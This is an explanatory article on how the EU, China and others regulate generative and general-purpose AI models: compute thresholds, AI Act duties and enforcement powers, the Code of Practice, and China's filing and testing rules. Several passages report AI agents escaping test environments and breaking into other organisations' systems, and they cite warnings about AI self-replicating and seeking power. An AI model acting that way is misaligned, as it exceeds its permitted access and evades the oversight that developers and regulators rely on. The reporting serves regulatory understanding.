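# How states govern generative AI, and which rules and institutions they share

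## What is governed, and what states can share

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a request. It became widely known after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and governments have since written laws, voluntary codes and international agreements for it. Most people use generative AI through a product, such as a chatbot or a photo editor. Each product relies on a model, the trained component that turns a request into an output. Much of the legal difficulty arises because one model can serve many products in many countries.

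Officials often call such models "general-purpose AI". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the term as a legal concept to the European Union's 2024 AI Act. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems.

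The terms "generative" and "general-purpose" overlap, but the first describes what a model produces and the second describes how many tasks it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, counts some models that predict protein structure as general-purpose, since researchers can adapt them to many tasks in biology. Schwab and colleagues note that in 2023 the think tank The Future Society reviewed 28 academic and policy definitions and found little agreement among them. A "frontier" model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

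### Training and training compute

The organisation that trains a model is its developer, though EU law uses the word "provider". The developer first collects and cleans a very large body of text, images or sound. It then pre-trains the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the model makes mistakes, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. In post-training, the developer refines the model with smaller datasets and rewards for good outputs. Somebody, often a different company, then combines the model with an interface, filters and other software to make a system that people can use. In the terms of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

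Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) observed in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that, up to the end of 2024, only a few countries and large companies had the money and data to do it. In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues reported that the majority of the most capable models were still in the United States and China.

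Several laws sort models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Legislators write these totals as powers of ten because they are so large. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second continuously would need about 317 years to reach 10^25, and ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^23 operations normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm that may come from the most capable models. California's Senate Bill 53, a state law of 2025, sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26. The largest training runs probably passed that figure in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety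 Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do, but it is only a rough guide to capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when a model is used, and less from larger training runs. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, further weakens the link between compute and capability. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. EU law makes some allowance for this by letting a developer argue that its model does not belong among the most capable despite passing 10^25, and by letting the Commission designate a model that falls below that threshold.

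### One model in four countries

Suppose a developer in the United States trains an image model, and a start-up in Brazil builds an editing tool on it. An advertising agency in Kenya uses the tool to make a picture for an advertisement, and a woman in Germany sees her own face in it. Each business controls a different part of this process, so a law can regulate something different at each stage.

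The American developer largely decides what the model can do. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children: the developer's choice of training data and its safety tuning determine whether a model can produce such images, which may then appear wherever the model is available. The United States can inspect or restrain the developer directly, while other governments can set conditions for entry to their markets. Under the AI Act, the developer's location makes no difference once it places a model on the EU market. The European Commission interprets this broadly to include downloads, integration into an application, and access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

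The Brazilian start-up decides how people access the model. It can add filters, label the pictures, or train the model further on its own images. Brazil can impose duties on the start-up, but the start-up may know little about the model it bought. The AI Act tries to address this by requiring developers to give firms that build on their models information about intended tasks, technical requirements and training data. Further training would rarely make the start-up a developer too, because in the Commission's view that happens only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

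The Kenyan agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. It writes the request and decides to publish the result. Kenya can govern the agency's use through a law on AI or through an older advertising or privacy law that doesn't mention AI.

The woman in Germany has controlled nothing, and the people she might want to act against are abroad. *Article 2* of the AI Act, which sets its scope, partly addresses this. It covers affected persons in the EU, along with foreign providers and deployers of AI systems whose output people use there. It would plausibly cover both the start-up and the agency if the advertisement ran in Germany. But the clause on output applies to systems, not models, so it does not by itself cover the American developer, who comes under the Act by placing the model on the EU market. The Act also leaves in force data-protection and consumer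 law, under which the woman may have a claim.

A state's law can apply to companies over which the state has little practical power. A German authority could probably make a German website remove the picture, but it would have much more difficulty obtaining the start-up's records from São Paulo or getting the model changed in California.

### Kinds of rule and kinds of release

Model-level rules place duties on whoever trains or releases a model, regardless of how people later use it. The argument for them is that every system built on a model inherits its abilities, and nobody can see the full range of those abilities from a single application. Use-level rules apply to whoever builds, offers or uses a particular application, and one reason for them is that harm often depends on context. A fake portrait may be harmless in a film script but do serious harm in an advertisement. A government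 with no AI developers on its territory can also adopt use-level rules, because firms that use AI still operate there.

Legislators can regulate both the uses of AI and the models themselves. The EU's AI Act sorted systems by their intended use, and legislators added duties for general-purpose models during negotiations, as Stanford's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024) recounts. China's 2023 measures instead apply to generative services that companies offer to the public.

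Rules also differ in force. A state can enforce binding law with a penalty or a court order, but it cannot enforce soft law, which consists of principles, codes and pledges, in this way. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, warns that people use the word "regulation" for both, so the public may count on protection that does not exist. One of its examples is the United Kingdom's 2023 "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", which included no binding requirements.

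In practice, the distinction between binding and non-binding rules is less clear. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. Yet the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a developer would be unwise to ignore them. Binding rules can also be short-lived. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers of very large models to report their training compute, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

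The way a developer releases its model affects everyone further along the chain. Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by the developer or its partners, whereas anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are free to all. "Open-weight" is a looser term than "open source". Meta's Llama models, for example, are open-weight, but most specialists would not call them open source because their licences are restrictive and their training code is not released.

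In the four-country example, if the model is closed, the American developer is involved each time someone makes a picture. It can cut off the start-up, watch for abuse, or correct a fault for all customers at once. If the start-up has downloaded the weights and runs them on its own machines, the developer can do none of this, and anyone with the skill can remove the model's safeguards. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which puts off many casual users, but nobody can recall the copies on private computers. A government that relied on the developer to prevent misuse then loses its main point of contact.

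### Five things that states can share

No government in the example has the developer, the start-up, the agency and the woman all within its own territory. Whether the woman gets a remedy may therefore depend on what the four states hold in common. A transnational foundation is something that several states share on a given matter, and it can take five forms:

- a definition, which gives a term the same meaning in each state;
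- a rule, which tells somebody what to do;
- information, which one state passes to the others;
- verification, a check on whether claims are true or duties met;
- enforcement, the power to impose a cost on whoever breaks the rule.

States may share one of these without sharing the others. For example, two countries can agree on the definition of a "serious incident" without reporting such incidents to each other.

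Similar laws connect states less than a shared foundation would, and even similar laws have been scarce. *Navigating Governance Paradigms* (Luna, Tan and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 official documents from the EU, the United States, China, Canada, the United Kingdom and Singapore. It sorted their provisions into 15 governance processes and found only one common to all six. This count has limits because it combines bills and guidelines with enacted law and reflects the texts as they stood in 2024. It also measures what the documents covered, and two states may cover the same process without exchanging anything.

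Civil aviation is a useful comparison because states have had decades to build shared arrangements for it. The Chicago Convention of 1944 established the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which now has 193 member states. The Convention's technical annexes define terms such as "aircraft" and "accident". Article 37 empowers ICAO to adopt and amend standards, aiming for as much uniformity as practicable.

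A state may depart from an ICAO standard, but Article 38, as set out in ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, requires it to notify the organisation at once of any difference between the standard and its own regulations or practices. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that does not follow the amendment has sixty days to give notice.

For verification, ICAO audits governments, not airlines or airports. Its auditors examine the legislation, resources and other capacities a state uses to oversee its aviation industry. ICAO publishes aggregated safety results on its website but shares security results only with other member states, in confidence.

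Enforcement is the weakest of the five. Interpreting and implementing the standards remains each state's sovereign responsibility, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But the Convention gives states some leverage over one another. Article 33, quoted in Sofema Aviation Services' *Article 33 of the Chicago Convention*, requires a state to recognise another's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the requirements behind them meet the Convention's minimum standards. A state whose oversight falls below the minimum therefore risks losing its aircraft's access to foreign airports. Lawyers and practitioners have long complained that ICAO does not secure uniform compliance, and the United States responded with its own scheme for assessing foreign aviation authorities.

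The comparison with AI is limited because a model's weights have no registry and can cross a border as a file, whereas every airliner has a state of registry and has to land somewhere, where inspectors can examine it. ICAO's audits also depend on there being a national regulator with something to oversee, and most states have no frontier developer.

### Chronology

Kerry and colleagues describe the release of ChatGPT as a watershed that set off policy initiatives in many governments and most multilateral organisations. The main events since then are these:

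- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- August 2023: China's Interim Measures for generative AI services take effect.
- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, and the G7 countries publish the Hiroshima principles and code of conduct.
- November 2023: the United Kingdom hosts the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park.
- May 2024: the Council of Europe adopts its Framework Convention on AI, and South Korea co-hosts the second summit.
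- 1 August 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force, the date in Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*.
- September 2024: the UN General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110, the Chinese company DeepSeek releases the weights of its R1 model, and the first International AI Safety Report appears.
- February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
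- 10 July 2025: independent experts submit the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to the European Commission.
- 2 August 2025: the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- September 2025: California enacts Senate Bill 53.
- 3 February 2026: the second International AI Safety Report appears.
- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit.
- 8 July 2026: the EU adopts the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).
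- 2 August 2026: the European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models begins.

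## Supervised duties for model developers in the European Union

The European Union regulates general-purpose models directly, and a single authority, the AI Office, supervises their developers. The office is a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The AI Act's rules for models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to investigate and fine developers since August 2026.

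### Which developers the rules cover

The rules cover any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission takes the view that they also apply when a developer uses a model internally, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

According to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the Act excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. This exclusion became contentious in 2026 after models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

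The AI Office will start supervising models released before 2 August 2025 only in August 2027, according to The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025). Until then, a company may have a new model under supervision and an older one that is not.

### Duties on every developer

*Article 53* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires every developer of a general-purpose model to do four things:

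- write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, keep this up to date, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting notices from rights holders who refuse to let others mine their works for data;
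- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, following the AI Office's template.

Developers of open-source models escape the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

Only the training summary has to be public. It may help copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work. The template requires developers to list their main data collections, as IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* explains. Several large developers were slow to comply and gave vague descriptions, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* (January 2026).

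### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

The Act ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines it as a risk that has a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes such risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, but the European Commission is now reviewing that threshold.

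Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, which can be before its release. Article 55 adds four duties, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the first two. Developers must evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. The other two duties are to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure against attack.

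In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission lists the harms it is concerned about, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Article 55 does not specify particular tests or an acceptable level of risk, so developers need more detailed guidance on how to comply.

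### The Code of Practice

Much of that guidance is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security concerns only those whose models pose systemic risk.

Signing a code of practice is voluntary. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a developer may rely on a code to show that it complies with the Act until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard still has the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

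Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops the chatbot Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta refused to sign any of the code.

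The Commission has given developers some reasons to sign the Code. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that, in its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories greater trust and warns other developers to expect more requests for information, in more detail. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

Signing the Code does not prove that a developer follows it. In November 2026, several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers wrote to EU leaders about this weakness. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results.

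### Enforcement powers since August 2026

The AI Office still prefers to begin informally. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough.

If the AI Office doubts a developer's assurance that its model gives little help to hackers, Article 91 lets it request the test results and any other documents it needs to check the claim. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself if these are insufficient, or after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Office may appoint panel experts to carry out the evaluation. It may also demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code.

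If the evaluation reveals a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission order the developer to comply or reduce the risk. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding before closing the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often agree to change their conduct without a formal finding that they broke the law.

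Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion. The same ceiling applies to a developer that ignores an information request, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or disobeys a corrective order. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for failures over information and access, although Christoph gives one of 1%.

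The Commission must share its preliminary findings with the developer and give it a chance to respond before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has narrower investigative powers over models than it has under some of its other digital laws. It generally cannot interview a model developer's staff or inspect its premises, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* (2025). Mondaq reports that the Commission can do both when it investigates AI systems under its exclusive supervision. Those include systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so a company that runs a chatbot on its own model could face an inspection over the chatbot. The AI Office has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules.

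### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, gives this date and the documents' title, "Simple request for information". Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* quotes.

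More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Virkkunen later said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety, and about twenty had to answer questions about copyright and training data. The Commission did not publish the names at first, but Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

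The safety questions covered security, evaluations by outside experts and how developers monitor models after release. The Commission also sent guidance on conducting outside evaluations. According to Mondaq, the copyright questions went to companies that had neither published detailed training summaries nor taken part in informal discussions with the AI Office.

By 9 November, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that, according to Virkkunen, the companies had answered the first questions and the office was analysing their replies. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies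 that month or in January. The Commission had not fined either company, and a spokesperson said only that it was assessing their replies.

Any such case may depend on the exemption for research. The incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover models at that stage. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, accepted that the rules do not apply to testing but argued that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

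The Act's wording gives some support to both sides. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, which would make little sense if nothing before release counted. But the article binds only developers of general-purpose models, and the definition of such models excludes those still in research before release. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide between these readings.

### Thirty-six people and the most advanced models

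The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Other counts are similar. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández).

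The safety group has about ten companies, so 36 people amount to fewer than four per company. That team can probably read what the companies send and pursue one or two serious cases. Testing several frontier models at once would be much harder, particularly as developers keep releasing new ones. The AI Office can bring in outside evaluators, but Christoph notes that few people have the necessary skills. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should focus on the few developers with the most capable models.

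The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. In a report Christoph cites, the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose models alone by 2030. The AI Office would still be well short of that with the additional staff.

The new powers improve the AI Office's access to models. In May 2026, OpenAI volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can now demand access for an evaluation and fine a developer that refuses. It is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September.

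The Commission's earlier enforcement against social media platforms suggests that fines may take time. The Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X. According to Christoph, none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, even though the Commission had a larger and more experienced team for that law.

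Political pressure could slow the AI cases further. In July 2026, the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another digital law. President Trump then accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences.

### What the Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU adopted in July 2026, did not change the timetable for model developers but delayed other parts of the Act. The main delay applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that companies and public authorities use in recruitment, credit scoring and border control. The dates in the table come from a European Commission press release and, for machine-readable marking, from Soares.

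| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
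| Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission sought the main delay because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready, a problem Virkkunen described to Euronews (2025). The Omnibus also added a ban on tools for making sexual deepfakes, which takes effect on 2 December 2026.

As a result, the Act's rules for models have taken effect before many of its rules for uses. If a company uses a general-purpose model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the model's developer already has duties that the Commission can enforce. The high-risk rules for the tool will not apply until December 2027, although data-protection and employment law already apply. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of some AI systems, including those built into very large online platforms, adding to the work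 of its small staff.

### Do EU rules become world rules?

EU law sometimes changes how companies behave elsewhere, which is often called the "Brussels effect". The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Many companies rebuilt their systems for storing data and obtaining consent to comply with it. After paying for this, they had little reason to maintain a second, weaker system for other countries.

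Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI is different because a developer can offer an identical model everywhere and vary only the documents that accompany it. European customers would receive full risk assessments and disclosures, while customers elsewhere would get the minimum that local law requires. Maintaining two sets of documents is cheap compared with building the model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, since reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the models themselves. But the EU would have to specify its requirements early enough to shape those models.

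Iradukunda (2025), whose work Schwab and colleagues also summarise, argues instead that companies that sign the Code of Practice would follow it worldwide. Iradukunda reasons that the Code's safety measures apply to the model as a whole, not to the individual products built with it, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much.

The two arguments are partly compatible because they concern different duties. Christoph's account fits well with the duty to provide documents to companies that build on a model. In the earlier advertisement example, the American developer could send detailed documents to a German customer and brief ones to the Brazilian start-up. Iradukunda's argument is more persuasive for measures such as safety training and protecting a model's weights from theft, because both companies would be using the same weights. The copyright policy may have a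 similar effect, since leaving a work out of the training data changes the model for everybody.

The influence is limited even for safety measures. Iradukunda's argument covers only companies that sign the Code, and Meta has not signed it. Developers of closed models can also vary some of the safeguards around the model, such as filters on requests, from country to country.

Other governments have generally not written the EU's approach into their own laws. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of those jurisdictions legally required model developers to evaluate their models. The study did not cover the United States or China.

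If developers follow the Code everywhere, people in Brazil and Kenya may benefit from safer models, but their governments gain no power to require the Code's measures and may not learn much about them. Christoph suggests that regulators abroad could build on information from EU enforcement, but Article 53 requires the AI Office to treat the documents it obtains from developers as confidential.

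## Registration before public release in China

China regulates generative AI mainly when a company offers a service to the public. Before opening a chatbot or image generator to people in mainland China, a company must normally assess the service's safety and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. By contrast, the EU's AI Office does not approve models in advance, so a developer can release one there before any official has examined it.

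The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. They took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Which services need a filing

Article 2 of the Measures covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China (AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). A company that provides the service through an API also counts as a provider. The Measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A bank can therefore give its own staff a chatbot, and a laboratory can train and test a model, without filing anything.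 A Chinese company that serves only customers abroad also appears to fall outside the Measures.

Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and a filing only from services offered to the public that have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define this phrase, which comes from older internet rules. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) describes the same condition in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in news feeds and online shops, and in the 2023 rules on synthetic text, voices and images.

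*What is China's AIGC Filing?*, Sabio's guide for foreign companies, includes coding assistants and customer-support tools among the products that may need a filing, even though the phrase might seem to exclude narrow tools that could hardly mobilise anyone.

### From assessment to launch

According to Sabio, a company needs a full filing if it developed the model itself, fine-tuned someone else's model or runs its own copy of one. If its application only calls a model that has already been through a filing, the company can register the application with the local cyberspace office instead.

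Suppose the start-up with the image editor were in Shanghai instead of Brazil. If its tool called a filed Chinese model through an API, the start-up would register the tool with Shanghai's cyberspace office. If it downloaded the model's weights and trained them further on its own images, it would need a full filing. In the EU, the same training would rarely give the start-up a developer's duties. A tool that called an unfiled American model would not qualify for registration. Sabio warns that foreign companies may discover late in development that their model or operating structure cannot support a filing.

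For a full filing, the company assesses its service and applies through the local cyberspace office, and the CAC completes the procedure nationally. Article 17 of the Measures does not explicitly require this before launch, but companies treat it as part of launching a product. The Measures set no deadline for the CAC and list no grounds for refusal. Once an application is live, its operator must display the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product page.

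The company's duties continue after launch. Article 9 makes it responsible as the producer of the content its service generates. If it discovers illegal output, it must stop and remove the material, retrain the model to correct the fault and report to the authorities. If users break the law with the service, it must warn them, limit their access or cut them off, and it must keep records and report them. Inspectors can require it to explain its training data, data-labelling rules and algorithms.

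Under Article 21, officials first apply the penalties for breaches in China's cybersecurity, data and personal-information laws. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Under Article 20, the CAC can ask other bodies to take "technical measures", presumably including blocking access, against services from abroad that break the rules.

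The authorities have acted against companies that skip the procedure. In 2025, the first phase of the CAC's national campaign against the misuse of AI targeted unfiled models. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, websites and AI platforms in Shanghai had taken down more than 2,700 non-compliant AI agents and about 820,000 pieces of illegal or prohibited information by June that year. Local penalties across the country were mostly for content or missing filings.

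A Shanghai court sentenced two people to prison, one for four years and the other for 18 months, for developing an AI app that produced obscene content for profit, People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* reported. Both had appealed.

### The size of the register

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a national filing and 955 applications had completed local registration, according to the latest official count in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The table compares these figures with earlier totals from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), from Sabio and from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). The 2024 figures are the end-of-2025 totals minus that year's additions.

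| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC added 497 services to its register in the first ten months of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. Registrations of applications grew even faster. ABC Color points out that these totals do not equal the number of models or companies in China, because the register counts services. The additions in September and October included three services that run on mobile phones and one that simulates human interaction, a kind of product that now has its own rules.

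### The national testing standard

The test questions and pass marks are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, rather than in the Measures. The authorities issued the standard on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard develops a technical document of February 2024, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). That document had already called for a security assessment of the hardware and software supply chain behind a model.

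Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the new standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The "GB/T" label means the standard is recommended, not mandatory. But its stated purposes include supporting filing, registration and testing. Regulators can also use it as a reference, so a company seeking approval has good reason to follow it.

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. It also sets a minimum number of test questions for each type.

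| Group | Types of risk | Examples | Minimum questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Discrimination by ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, using a person's likeness without permission | 20 |
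| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful content in medicine or finance | 20 |

A company must assemble at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 types and every language and medium the service supports, and update them at least once a month. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130 questions, 850 of them in the first two groups. The company can choose how to distribute the remaining 870 or more.

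Testers then draw at least 1,000 questions and judge the model's answers by hand, and draw at least another 1,000 for software to judge. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. This threshold applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a company should not be able to use a keyword filter on the answers to help a poor model pass. The standard does, however, require services to screen what users type.

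A separate test measures refusals. The company prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and testers draw at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from the first set and no more than 5% of those drawn from the second.

The permitted questions include some about China's system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model cannot pass by avoiding these subjects altogether. But an answer about Chinese history fails the content test if testers think it harms the national image. In effect, the two tests push developers to train models to give acceptable answers on sensitive subjects.

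The standard also covers a model's training data. If more than 5% of a sample from a source is "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company may not use that source. Testers later check at least 4,000 items of each kind of data by hand and expect at least 96% of them to pass.

The 90% pass rate and the 5% limit on bad data are in the main text of the standard, but the question counts and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference", which leaves more room to depart from them.

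### Weapons, hacking and loss of control

None of the 31 types specifically covers help with weapons or cyberattacks, or an AI system that escapes human control. Instructions for making a nerve agent might count as endangering national security or someone's health. But the company writes its own questions, and it could meet the minimum for both types without asking about chemical weapons.

The method is also poorly suited to these risks. Judging single answers shows whether a model produces prohibited text, but not whether an AI agent could break into a network over several hours of work. The standard does require companies to check for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and to monitor attacks on the model itself.

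China's most detailed official treatment of severe risks is in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of 15 September 2025. The standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency response team, both under the CAC, published it. Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the framework is non-binding guidance.

The framework warns that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also warns that AI may one day acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power, with a risk of it "vying with humanity for control" (quoted in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). It proposes leaving sensitive weapons data out of training, keeping final decisions with people, and building "circuit breakers" that could stop a system in an extreme situation.

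Under the framework, regulators would also grade risks on five levels, from low to "extremely serious", based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Each regulator would have to adapt the scheme to its own sector.

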